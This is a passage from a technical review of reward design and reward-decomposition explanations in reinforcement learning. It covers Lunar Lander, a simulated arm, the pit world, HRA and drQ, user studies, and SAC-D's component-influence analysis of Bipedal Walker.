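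The average success rate was 63% for the six who saw the score and 20% for the five who didn't. The first group also reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in success rates was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which looked only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The result is encouraging, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

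The averages also hide nearly all-or-nothing results. Without the score, four participants got 0% and one got 99%. With it, three got 99% or more and the others got 60%, 17% and 0%. The weights of four participants show why a good score doesn't guarantee a good agent:

| Participant | Distance | Tilt | Each engine | Crash | Safe landing | TAC | Landed on pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no score) | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0% |
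| B (saw score) | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.62 | 100% |
| C (saw score) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 17% |
| D (saw score) | 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0% |

The rewards of A and B are almost the same, and A's has the higher TAC, yet A's agents never landed on the pad and B's always did. B's reward had no engine penalties, a much smaller penalty for tilting, and a tiny reward for speeding up. The engine penalties are an obvious possible cause, because firing one engine for 100 steps subtracts 10 under A's reward, which cancels the whole bonus for landing safely. But the tilt penalty could also be the cause, and nobody can tell which it was without training more agents.

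C rewarded only safe landings. This reward ranks the clips well but is too sparse to learn from reliably, which TAC doesn't measure.

D seems to have made a simpler mistake. In this task, a negative weight on distance rewards the lander for getting closer to the pad, so D's positive weight rewarded it for moving away. One participant in the other group did the same, and another gave the agent 20 points for crashing. All three rewards led to a success rate of 0% and had the three lowest TAC scores in the study, between 0.24 and 0.42. The score seems good at revealing this kind of error, but scores above about 0.6 were little help in predicting which rewards would work.

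Even with the score, participants changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that adjusts the weights to maximise a smoothed version of TAC. Using the 148 judgements, the program produced rewards with an average success rate of 70%, about as good as those of the participants who saw the score. The reward that comes with Lunar Lander, also designed by hand, reached 100%.

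### A simulated arm that tolerates rough weights

Tuning isn't always this delicate. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In the main tasks, the arm had to press a button of the right colour, point at a sphere or follow a moving one. Training one policy could take 12 to 72 hours, so finding weights by trial and error would have been slow.

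Their reward has only three terms: a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the distance between the fingertip and the target, and an optional penalty for effort. The team added the terms one at a time, which made it possible to see what each one did. In the button task:

- With only the bonus, the agent learned to press the green button and made uncoordinated movements towards the other three. A larger bonus didn't help.
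- With only the distance penalty, it moved to the right button but touched it from the side without pressing it.
- With the bonus and an effort penalty, it didn't move at all.
- With the bonus and the distance penalty, it succeeded almost every time.

The team then varied the weight of the bonus while keeping the other weights fixed. At 0 and 0.25, success rates were low. At 0.5, 8, 50 and 100, the agents succeeded every time, except those whose effort penalty was for rapid changes in the turning force at the joints. The weight could therefore vary by a factor of 200 without affecting the other agents' success, although very large values sometimes slowed learning.

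The agent may fail at low weights because pressing the right button makes the next colour appear, which leaves its finger far from the target again. By resting its finger against the button instead, it can delay the next distance penalty until the time limit for that button. A very small bonus might not make up for losing that delay.

The weight on the effort penalty needed more careful tuning. When it was too high, the arm either stayed still, rose without bending, or stopped short of some of the buttons, depending on how the team measured effort. If an arm doesn't move, its reward may have too large an effort penalty or no distance term, and these problems need different fixes. Selder and colleagues advise leaving effort out unless the movements are unstable, for example if the arm trembles.

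The rules didn't fully carry over between tasks. When the arm had to follow a moving sphere, the bonus alone was enough for accurate tracking, possibly because the agent earned it on every step inside the sphere. A high success rate could also hide odd behaviour. Some agents pressed the red button with the back of the hand, which counted as a success but is a poor model of how people press buttons.

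### When small changes in weight matter

The arm's bonus and distance penalty favour the same behaviour because the fingertip has to reach the button before pressing it, so a larger bonus doesn't draw the agent away from the target. In Hungry-Thirsty, a reward for not being thirsty helps the agent find water, but it also competes with the reward for leaving the water to eat. An effort penalty competes with almost every other term, because every useful movement takes effort. Designers need to take the most care when weighting terms that the agent can satisfy by neglecting the task.

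A small change to the weight of such a term matters only if the weight is close to a threshold. In the thirsty participant's reward, the second number was 0.5. By the same rough arithmetic as before, going for food is the better plan only if that number is below about 0.3 when food and water are nine steps apart, and below about 0.7 when they are three steps apart. The participant's reward therefore worked at three steps but failed at nine. A value of 0.1 would have worked in both layouts, and changing it to 0.05 or 0.2 would not have changed the best plan.

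However, tuning can't make up for a missing term. Without a distance penalty in the reward, the arm never learned to press all four buttons, whatever bonus weight the team tried.

The arm study is also not direct evidence against overfitting, because it varied the weights and the task, whereas Booth and colleagues varied the learner. A bonus that works at both 0.5 and 100 with one learning algorithm might work over a narrower range with another, particularly one that is sensitive to the size of the rewards.

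A designer can look for thresholds without training an agent for every set of weights. If she records the total for each reward component in a few runs, including good ones, failed ones and one in which the agent does nothing, she can recalculate each run's return for any weights. For the intersection, three runs are enough to show that a collision penalty of 10 makes driving better than parking even if one crossing in seven ends in a crash. The method covers only the plans she has thought to record, so it would have missed the boat circling in the lagoon until someone saw it happen.

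## Explaining a decision by splitting its value into reward components

Recorded runs show how much each reward component added up to over an episode, but explaining a single action requires knowing how much reward the agent expected from each component when it chose. In reward decomposition, the designer gives the learning algorithm the components separately, and the agent learns a Q-value for each one as well as for their sum. The RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge did a simple version of this by keeping separate estimates for the task reward and the exploration bonus.

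### Why the component values add up

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of m components, the Q-value is

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ·(w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + … + wₘ·Rₘ) ]

where Σ adds up all future steps t, and E is the average over everything that chance might do. We can collect the terms by component instead of by step. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, even when the quantities tend to rise and fall together, so

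Q(s, a) = w₁·Q₁(s, a) + w₂·Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘ·Qₘ(s, a)

Each Qₖ is the return the agent would expect from following the same policy if component k were the only reward. In the pit world, for example, walking to the goal was worth −3.26 from the step penalty and +3.87 from the goal, or about +0.62 in total.

### One policy for every component

The component values add up to the total value only if every component is evaluated under the same policy. Ordinary Q-learning breaks this condition when run on each component separately, because it assumes the agent will next take whichever action is best for that component.

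Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method, HRA, that does this. It moves each component's estimate towards

Rₖ + γ·max Qₖ(s′, ·)

where s′ is the next state. The agent then takes the action with the highest sum of component values.

The pit world shows what can go wrong. Suppose the step penalty is 0.5 and an HRA agent has learned every component perfectly, including the goal. At the start, its values are:

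| Component | Best plan for this component alone | Wait | Step towards the goal | Jump into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | End the episode quickly, in the pit | −0.950 | −1.355 | −0.500 |
| Pit | Never enter the pit | 0 | 0 | −3.000 |
| Goal | Walk to the goal | 3.487 | 3.874 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2.537 | 2.519 | −3.500 |

Waiting has the highest sum, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it keeps waiting forever, for a return of −5. Its estimate of 2.537 is impossible, since the best return from the start is 0.62. The "Wait" column also makes no sense as an explanation, because it combines a low step penalty from jumping on the next step, no pit penalty from never jumping, and a goal reward from walking away.

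HRA's designers wanted to speed up learning rather than to explain decisions, and they noted that the summed values generally don't lead to the best policy. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own component, and their agent averaged 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with a reported human score of 15,693. For this game, they estimated all the components under the same policy, but that policy moved at random, so the values didn't describe what the agent itself would do.

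An early version of this agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. The team found that when only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating, and the agent couldn't finish the level. They fixed this by rescaling the eating values to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that running Q-learning separately for each component leads to worse behaviour overall. The paper used Sarsa instead, an algorithm that updates each estimate with the action the agent actually takes next. All the components then share one policy, but that policy includes the random moves the agent makes to explore. If an agent picks one of four moves at random on 10% of steps, it has a 2.5% chance of falling on each step beside a cliff. With a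 penalty of 10, each of those steps lowers the cliff component by about 0.25, even if the finished agent, which no longer explores, would never fall.

### A shared next action

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, avoided both problems with a method they call drQ. After the agent takes action a in state s, the method does the following:

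1. Record the reward r_c from each component c, and the next state s′.
2. Add up the component Q-values for each action in s′, and find the action a⁺ with the highest total.
3. Move every component's estimate Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺).

The only difference from HRA is that every component uses the same a⁺. The difference from Sarsa is that a⁺ is the action the agent currently rates highest, even if it takes a different action to explore.

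Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component's estimate converges to its true value under the best overall policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. Standard proofs for Q-learning assume that updates shrink the error. This may not be true of the separate components early in training, so those proofs don't cover them, but the team showed that it becomes true after a finite number of updates.

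The proof applies to Q-values stored in a table. The team also built a neural-network version, which has no such guarantee. Other researchers have used the same idea in methods such as RD², which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares with HRA. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for wireless networks, still presents drQ as its main example of reward decomposition.

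### Comparing two actions

A list of component values for one action is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A reward difference explanation therefore compares two actions in the same state by subtracting one set of values from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. Suppose a car is deciding whether to overtake or stay behind a lorry, and the differences for overtaking are:

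- Progress +5, speed +3, lane position +1.
- Collision risk −4, comfort −2, fuel −0.5.

The total is +2.5, so the car overtakes. With twenty terms, such a list would be tiring to read at every decision. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest components that settle the choice:

1. Add up the disadvantages. Here they come to 6.5.
2. Take the largest advantages, in order, until their sum exceeds that number. Progress and speed are enough, because 5 + 3 = 8.
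3. Leave out the smallest advantage just chosen, which leaves 5, and find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than this. Collision risk and comfort are enough, because 4 + 2 = 6.

The third step shows that the explanation needs both advantages, because progress alone would not outweigh the disadvantages in collision risk and comfort. If an action is at least as good as the alternative on every component, the explanation is empty.

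Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, tested an earlier version that lists only the advantages. Their agent collected fruit on a grid where lightning could strike. The reward had nine components, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one state, moving right instead of up had disadvantages totaling 0.20, and the advantages from three fruits, totaling 0.22, were enough to outweigh them. Across all pairs of actions, one component was enough in the vast majority of cases.

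Each of these explanations covers one decision by a trained agent. MacGlashan and colleagues also used component values during training and derived from them a measure of each component's influence.

### The jump into the pit

Suppose the pit-world agent that has never found the goal faces a step penalty of 0.5. It has been standing still and is comparing a jump with more waiting. If it waits, it expects to keep standing still.

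| Component | Jump | Wait | Jump minus wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | −0.5 | −5 | +4.5 |
| Pit | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −3.5 | −5 | +1.5 |

The total of +1.5 shows only that the agent rates jumping higher. The components show that it gives up 3 points for the pit to avoid 4.5 points of step penalties. With a step penalty below 0.33, the agent stops jumping because the penalties it would avoid add up to less than 3 points.

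The zero is the most useful number in the table because it shows that the agent doesn't expect to reach the goal after either action, which the total doesn't show. The minimal sufficient explanation omits it because a component with no difference between the actions can't affect the choice. That explanation lists the step penalty as the advantage and the pit as the disadvantage. A designer who read only that would probably remove the penalty and get an agent that stands still, so she needs the full list to diagnose the problem.

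Even the full list doesn't explain why the agent gives up on the goal. With a penalty of 1.3, an agent with accurate values also jumps, and since it would jump on the next step anyway, its goal difference between jumping and waiting is zero too. To tell the two agents apart, the designer has to compare jumping with the first step towards the goal:

| Component, jump minus first step | Penalty 0.5, goal never found | Penalty 1.3, accurate values |
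|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | +4.5 | +7.17 |
| Pit | −3 | −3 |
| Goal | 0 | −3.87 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.29 |

The second agent's value estimates show that it gives up 3.87 points by not walking to the goal, so the fault lies in the reward. The first agent's estimates show nothing to gain from walking there. It may never have reached the goal, or it may have reached it without the value spreading back to the start. A log of visits to the goal would show which of these happened.

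The size of the differences also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Once the first agent has learned to jump, waiting means standing still for one step and then jumping, so the differences between jumping and waiting shrink to +0.45 and −0.3, for a total of +0.15. These numbers are small because they measure only the effect of delaying the jump by one step, but a designer might misread them as a sign that the agent is nearly indifferent.

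### Cliffs and a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested their method in two environments. Cliffworld is a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasures. The agent's reward is -10 for falling off a cliff, 10 for a gold bar, and 1 or 15 for a treasure, depending on which one it reaches. Cliffs, treasures and the monster end the episode. Because the team could solve this grid exactly, they could check the learned components against the true ones.

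The neural-network versions of drQ and Sarsa both found the best policy, and their component estimates ended up with almost no error. HRA failed. In the cell directly below the larger treasure, its agent kept moving right, into a wall, until the episode ended, instead of moving up to collect 15 points.

The components showed that for every action except going up, HRA predicted nearly the full treasure reward plus an extra reward for gold. It valued the gold as if the agent would fetch it next, and the treasure as if the agent would go straight up. So the agent put off the treasure for gold it never fetched, much as the HRA agent in the pit world waits forever.

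The other environment was Lunar Lander, with the same kinds of reward terms as in MacGlashan and colleagues' version, except that one term covered both legs. The drQ and Sarsa agents learned to land consistently. But when the team examined individual decisions, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost always determined the agents' choices, even close to the ground, where the team had expected the crash penalty to matter most.

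That finding suggests the reward may be faulty but doesn't prove it. A skilled agent can usually recover from one poorly chosen engine burst, so two actions may differ little in crash risk even if the crash penalty was essential during training. To find out whether the shaping rewards had changed the best policy, the team would have needed to compare the agent with one trained without them.

The HRA lander had a clearer fault. The agent had learned large positive values for some components that could only be negative under any policy, such as the penalty for speed. The team traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could push these estimates slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the error. In the total, the wrong positive values would have blended in with the legitimate ones.

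A designer can run this sign check on any agent whose value is split into reward components, without knowing the best policy. But these were case studies by the method's inventors, who didn't compare how quickly people find such faults with and without the components.

### Tests with people

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether component values help people with no training in AI in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map each turn. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars for the six reward components of each action. A third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw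 it with both the bars and the maps.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

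The result most relevant to diagnosis concerns a fault in the agent, which predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forces even when it attacked enemies. In fact, it attacked friends only when it had no other option. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values reflected the random attacks on friends it made while exploring during training. Of the roughly 62 participants who had seen the bars, only eight noticed that the predicted penalties were excessive, and no one without the bars did.

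The bars didn't consistently help people predict the agent's next move, and no group got better at it over time. At one decision, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. Seeing both explanations could also be too much. At three decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

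In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked the narrower question of whether people could work out an agent's priorities. They trained agents with different reward weights to drive on a motorway or play Pacman. Participants judged, for example, whether a car gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people took part in the motorway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

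Some participants saw short videos, and others saw still images with component bars. Half of each group saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a summary method that looks for states where the choice of action matters most. The other half saw moments picked at random.

The bars improved accuracy in both studies. The summaries helped only in Pacman, and only for people who didn't see the bars. Adding summaries to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped in close cases. For example, one car earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both bars and summaries judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars alone, 26% for summaries alone and 18% for neither. The uncertainty ranges for the 55% and 44% figures overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

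Although they gave better answers, people who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than people who watched the summary videos. A designer therefore can't judge how well an explanation works by how helpful it feels.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task also suited the bars unusually well, because participants had to compare reward components and the bars displayed them. In Pacman, they had used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct. Their agents also learned with HRA's separate updates, so the numbers in the bars may have been poor predictions of what would happen next, even though the agents compared those numbers when they chose.

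Neither study tested whether reward designers could find and fix a fault. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation, so researchers evidently still don't think the bars are enough on their own.

### Do the components match the causes?

Component values depend on how the designer wrote the reward. In the pit world, a step penalty of 0.5 with an alive bonus of 0.3 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.2 alone, but the two versions have different explanations. For jumping instead of standing still, the first version gives +4.5 for the penalty and −2.7 for the bonus, while the second gives +1.8 for the penalty. Neither explanation is more correct. The split is still useful if the designer can edit each component, because the differences between actions then show which edits would change the agent's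 choice.

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that component values don't show what in the environment produced them. They trained an agent on Gopher, a video game in which a farmer earns one reward for hitting a gopher and another for filling its holes. A saliency map for the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard instead of the hole. A designer who saw only a high value for filling holes would not have suspected this.

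Their remedy is to train the network to identify which parts of the input matter for each reward. In a simpler version, the agent also predicted each immediate reward, which produced more sensible maps but lowered its score by about 8%. The evidence about the scoreboard is not conclusive, because it comes from a saliency map, and Lu and colleagues warn that such maps can mislead. They also report difficulties when the rewards depend on each other, as in Ms. Pac-Man.

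Component values are useful for diagnosis even though they are only the agent's estimates, because the agent acts on those estimates. In the pit world, the agent's estimate for the goal is zero, although walking there would earn 3.87. When learning has failed, the designer needs to see errors like this one.

The designer can test the estimates by letting the agent continue from a state and adding up the discounted rewards for each component. Large gaps between these sums and the predictions suggest that the agent has learned badly. Close agreement is weaker evidence that it has learned well, because the test covers only what the agent does. For example, the pit world agent predicts the result of its jump perfectly, so the designer would have to steer it along the ten-step route to expose its mistake about the goal.

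### Splitting an existing reward with a language model

Many agents have already learned from a single total reward, and their designers may not want to retrain them. The value of a decision can still be split into reward components, because the split holds for any fixed policy, including a finished agent's. The designer needs only a version of the reward function that returns the terms separately and a simulator in which to run the agent.

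*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to split a reward function into components. The model receives the function's code and a description of the task, and rewrites the function to return each component separately with a name. The system then simulates what the agent will do next, plots each component over time and has a language model explain the plot.

The team tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at target levels. The reward has a penalty for the error in each level and a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at one point, the plot showed that the error in the second tank accounted for most of the penalty at first. The system explained that the agent was prioritizing that tank and would then bring both levels closer to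 their targets.

GPT-4.1 matched 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation about 97% of the time, but Kim and colleagues didn't separately score how well it split the reward. The tank reward is also an easy case because its formula is already a sum of three terms. The product of driving and alignment rewards in the Isaac Sim tutorial, by contrast, can't be split into one component for each.

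A designer can catch many errors by running the old and new reward functions on the same recorded steps and checking that the components add up to the original reward at each step. That test would not catch a misnamed component or two terms merged into one, so she also has to read the code.

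## The walker that stood still: finding the penalty that blocked learning

A designer can also keep the reward components separate throughout training and watch a fault develop. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI did this with a simulated robot that tended to stand still instead of learning to walk.

### Four rewards and an obstacle course

Bipedal Walker is a two-legged robot, and the agent controls a motor at each hip and knee. The "hardcore" version of the task adds ladders, stumps and pits. According to *Bipedal Walker*, a documentation page from Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments, the agent earns a little over 300 points for moving forward to the end of the course. It loses 100 points for falling and a small amount for using the motors. A fourth reward component discourages head movement.

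An untrained agent falls far more often than it makes progress. Suppose it staggers across 5% of the course and then falls. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, it earns 15 points and loses 100, for a total of −85. Until it can cover about a third of the course before falling, the agent scores higher by standing still, which earns about 0 but gives it no practice at walking.

A designer who saw only the motionless robot would have several possible explanations. She might well blame the penalty for using the motors, because the simulated arm with an effort penalty also stayed still. The agent's total value estimates wouldn't identify the cause, because they show only which action the agent rates higher.

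### One output per component

The agents in the previous section chose from a short list of actions, so they could compare a Q-value for each. The walker chooses four motor speeds from a continuous range, so its possible actions can't all be listed. Actor-critic methods handle this with two networks. The actor chooses an action, the critic estimates its Q-value, and training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

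MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic's estimate in three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output on its own component, using the algorithm's normal update.
3. Multiply the outputs by their weights, add them up, and use the total to improve the actor.

Every output evaluates the same policy, so the weighted outputs add up to the total Q-value. Because the weights enter only at the third step, a designer can also change a weight during training without changing what any output has to predict. In an ordinary agent, the same change would make the critic's existing estimates out of date.

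The team applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. Their version, SAC-D, treats the bonus as another component, so the walker's critic has five outputs. The simplest version of SAC-D performed much worse than ordinary SAC and needed two changes to match it.

The first change concerns SAC's use of two critics. Agents tend to favour actions that a critic overrates, so SAC uses the lower of two estimates. Suppose the two critics make these predictions for an action:

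| | Forward progress | Falling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Critic B | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Lower value for each component | 4 | −8 | −4 |

Taking the lower value for each component gives a total of −4, which is far lower than either critic's total. SAC-D instead finds the critic with the lower total, here A, and uses all of its predictions.

The second change deals with interference between the outputs, which share most of the critic's network, so an update that improves one prediction can make another worse. It uses conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from research on learning several tasks at once. At each step, CAGrad reweights the components' updates to give the most help to the component that would otherwise benefit least. In the team's experiments, it tended to give less weight to components with very large errors, which kept them from dominating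 training.

CAGrad is slow because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. On the hardcore walker, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D without CAGrad ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. At those speeds, a million steps take about 1.6, 2 and 10.7 hours respectively. The team used a general-purpose solver and suggested that a different one might be faster.

### Results in eight environments

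The comparison covered Lunar Lander, both versions of Bipedal Walker, and the simulated bodies Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The team used published settings for SAC and didn't retune them for SAC-D. SAC-D with CAGrad had a slightly higher average than SAC over the middle half of the scores, though its scores varied more.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than the other methods. Ant episodes rarely end in failure, so the critic is trained on few failures. When an episode does end, the robot can no longer earn progress rewards or incur motor penalties, so several of the critic's outputs can have large errors at once. In ordinary SAC, errors in the progress reward and the motor penalty may partly cancel. Removing the early endings made the gap between SAC and SAC-D much smaller.

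SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC on the hardcore walker. The team checked whether the advantage came from collecting experience and training on separate machines, but it remained when they synchronized the two. They don't claim to know when splitting the value will improve performance. They aimed to get the extra information without making the agent worse, and they succeeded, though it took considerably more computing time.

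### How to measure influence

A component can have a large value without affecting what the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore defined a component's influence as the distance between the action that the best policy would take and the action that the best policy would take if the component were missing from the reward. Measuring this exactly would require a new policy for every component, so they use a shortcut:

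1. Take the action that the current policy chooses in a given state.
2. Find the gradient of the total Q-value at that action. This shows which change to the action would raise the total fastest, and how fast.
3. Find the same gradient after leaving one component out of the total.
4. Subtract one gradient from the other and measure the length of the difference.

As a formula, the influence of component i is

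influence = λ · ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is a step size that is the same for every component. Dividing each influence by the sum of them all gives each component's share.

The team illustrates the idea with three components and a two-dimensional action. We can see the same pattern with an action a that is a single number. Suppose the component values are

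Q₁ = −(a − 4)², Q₂ = −9a², Q₃ = 100

The first component favours a = 4. The second favours a = 0 and is nine times as sensitive to the choice. The third is worth 100 whatever the agent does. The total is highest at a = 0.4. If we remove one component at a time and choose the best action again, we get:

| Component removed | New best action | Change in action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 4 | 3.6 |
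| Third | 0.4 | 0 |

The third component has by far the largest value but no influence, because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. The same could be true of the survival bonus in Hopper whenever no available action risks a fall. The first component has little influence because the second outweighs it.

The shortcut can give a different answer. Subtracting the two gradients leaves only the gradient of the removed component, so the shortcut measures influence by how steeply that component's weighted value changes with the action. At a = 0.4, the first two components have slopes of +7.2 and −7.2, which must cancel because otherwise the agent could do better by changing its action. The shortcut therefore gives them equal influence, even though removing the second would change the action nine times as much as removing the first. At a = 0.5 the slopes are 7 and −9, and at a = 0.3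 they are 7.4 and −5.4, so a small error in the action can reverse the components' ranking.

A high influence therefore shows that a component weighs heavily in the current choice of action, but not how differently the agent would act without that component.

### Why the walker stood still

Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than forward progress, but this reversed as the agent improved. The forward reward the agent earned and the critic's predictions of it both started near zero. In many episodes, the agent stood still and the critic predicted no forward progress.

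The forward predictions roughly matched the rewards, so the critic was right about what the current policy would earn. The problem was that the agent had no experience of doing better, as with the zero for the goal in the pit world. The influence measurement suggested that the penalty for falling was the reason, and MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that this penalty was discouraging exploration.

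They also followed a more experienced agent through one run. Forward progress had more influence than falling except at two points. At the first, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and falling had more influence until it regained its balance. At the second, the robot got stuck and stopped. Falling again had more influence, which suggests that an agent that can't advance would rather stand than fall. If the obstacle can be passed, the agent may need to explore more.

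### Weakening the penalty at first

To remedy this, the team started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. At 0.01, a fall subtracts 1 point instead of 100, so staggering across 5% of the course before falling scores +14 instead of −85. By the time the full penalty returns, the agent has some experience of walking. Training still ends with the original reward, as it would under the rising collision penalties that Knox and colleagues suggested for cars.

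The team ran ten trials with the schedule and ten without it, and compared forward progress in test episodes over the first 200,000 training steps. They report that agents with the schedule made significantly more progress and learned faster. They plot the two learning curves but don't give a number for the difference. Forward progress also dominated the influence measurements from early on. SAC-D eventually learned to walk well without the schedule, so in these experiments the penalty delayed learning instead of preventing it.

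The published schedule contains an inconsistency that matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. After a warm-up of 100 training steps, the weight at step t is

w = tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100))

The paper describes this weight as coming close to 1 after a million steps, but the formula reaches 0.76 after 2,600 steps and 0.999 after about 10,000. The formula would fit the description if 0.0004 were replaced with 0.000004. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty was weak for most of the training or only for the first 1%.

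Weakening the suspected penalty improved early progress, which supports the diagnosis. The team didn't compare the schedule with a permanently smaller penalty or a stronger forward reward, so it's unclear whether a schedule is the best remedy.

Other researchers have used similar schedules without splitting the value. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) trains an agent on some of the reward terms and then switches to the full reward, while reusing stored experience. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) describes a version of a mobile-robot task in which this kind of schedule caused a problem. The second phase halved the outcome reward while adding auxiliary terms, so the agent could score better by pursuing the auxiliary terms alone, which hindered learning the task. Keeping the outcome reward at full strength avoided the problem. The comparison used only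 three random seeds, but it shows that a designer should check which behaviour earns the most reward in each phase.

### A missing input in Lunar Lander

Splitting the value can also reveal a fault unrelated to the reward. In Lunar Lander, a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, according to the documentation in the source file, *lunar lander*. Each leg touching the ground earns 10 points. The agent loses 0.3 points for each frame it fires the main engine and 0.03 for each frame it fires a side engine.

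MacGlashan and colleagues trained an agent that landed successfully, then compared its predictions for each reward component with the rewards it later received. Near the end of an episode, all the predictions flattened out. This was correct for most components, but the prediction for the landing reward should have kept rising, because the reward was discounted less as it got closer.

The cause was a delay in the simulator. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a landed craft ends the episode only once the physics software classifies it as at rest. The agent's eight inputs cover position, speed, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground, but not how long the craft has been still. With a discount factor of 0.99, a landing reward of 100 is worth about 67 from 40 steps away and 90 from 10 steps away. The inputs are the same at both moments, so the critic has to make the same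 prediction.

The team added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. To test it, they recorded 2,000 flights and trained two new networks to predict the landing reward, one with the extra input and one without. They then compared the predictions with the actual returns over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings:

| Inputs | Typical error | Correlation with actual return |
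|---|---|---|
| Original eight | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time at rest | 1.05 | 0.996 |

This shows that the input improved the predictions, but not that it improved the landings, which were already successful. A designer who had noticed the error only in the total might have tried a larger landing reward, which would have increased the error because the critic still couldn't predict how soon the reward would arrive.

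The same agent sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, which is impossible. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found similar errors in their own lander. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected theirs by capping the crash component's training targets at zero and penalising positive predictions. The predictions became easier to interpret, but the agent's performance didn't change. For the demonstration, the team cut the agent's memory from a million steps to 20,000, the setting where the fault was most obvious.

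### What only retraining can show

In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, tilt and speed had a large influence throughout training, while several other components never did. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely too much on shaping and the weaker components may be unnecessary or need more attention. Only retraining without those terms could confirm this, as with Juozapaitis and colleagues' similar finding.

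The component values describe only the current policy. Suppose the walker stands still and correctly predicts 0 for both forward progress and falling. Multiplying those zeros by new weights still gives 0, so reweighting the predictions can't show that an agent trained with a smaller falling penalty would learn to walk.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the same kind of split to adjust agents after training, by changing the weights on their component values. The paper notes that this differs from training an agent on fewer reward terms. The component values are still based on the agent following its old policy on later steps, even though the new weights have changed what it does.

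An ablation that removes a component and retrains the agent does answer the question. The drawback is the number of runs, shown here with ten repeats of each:

| Environment | Components | Full reward, then remove each in turn | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 50 runs | 160 runs |
| Lunar Lander | 9 | 100 runs | 5,120 runs |

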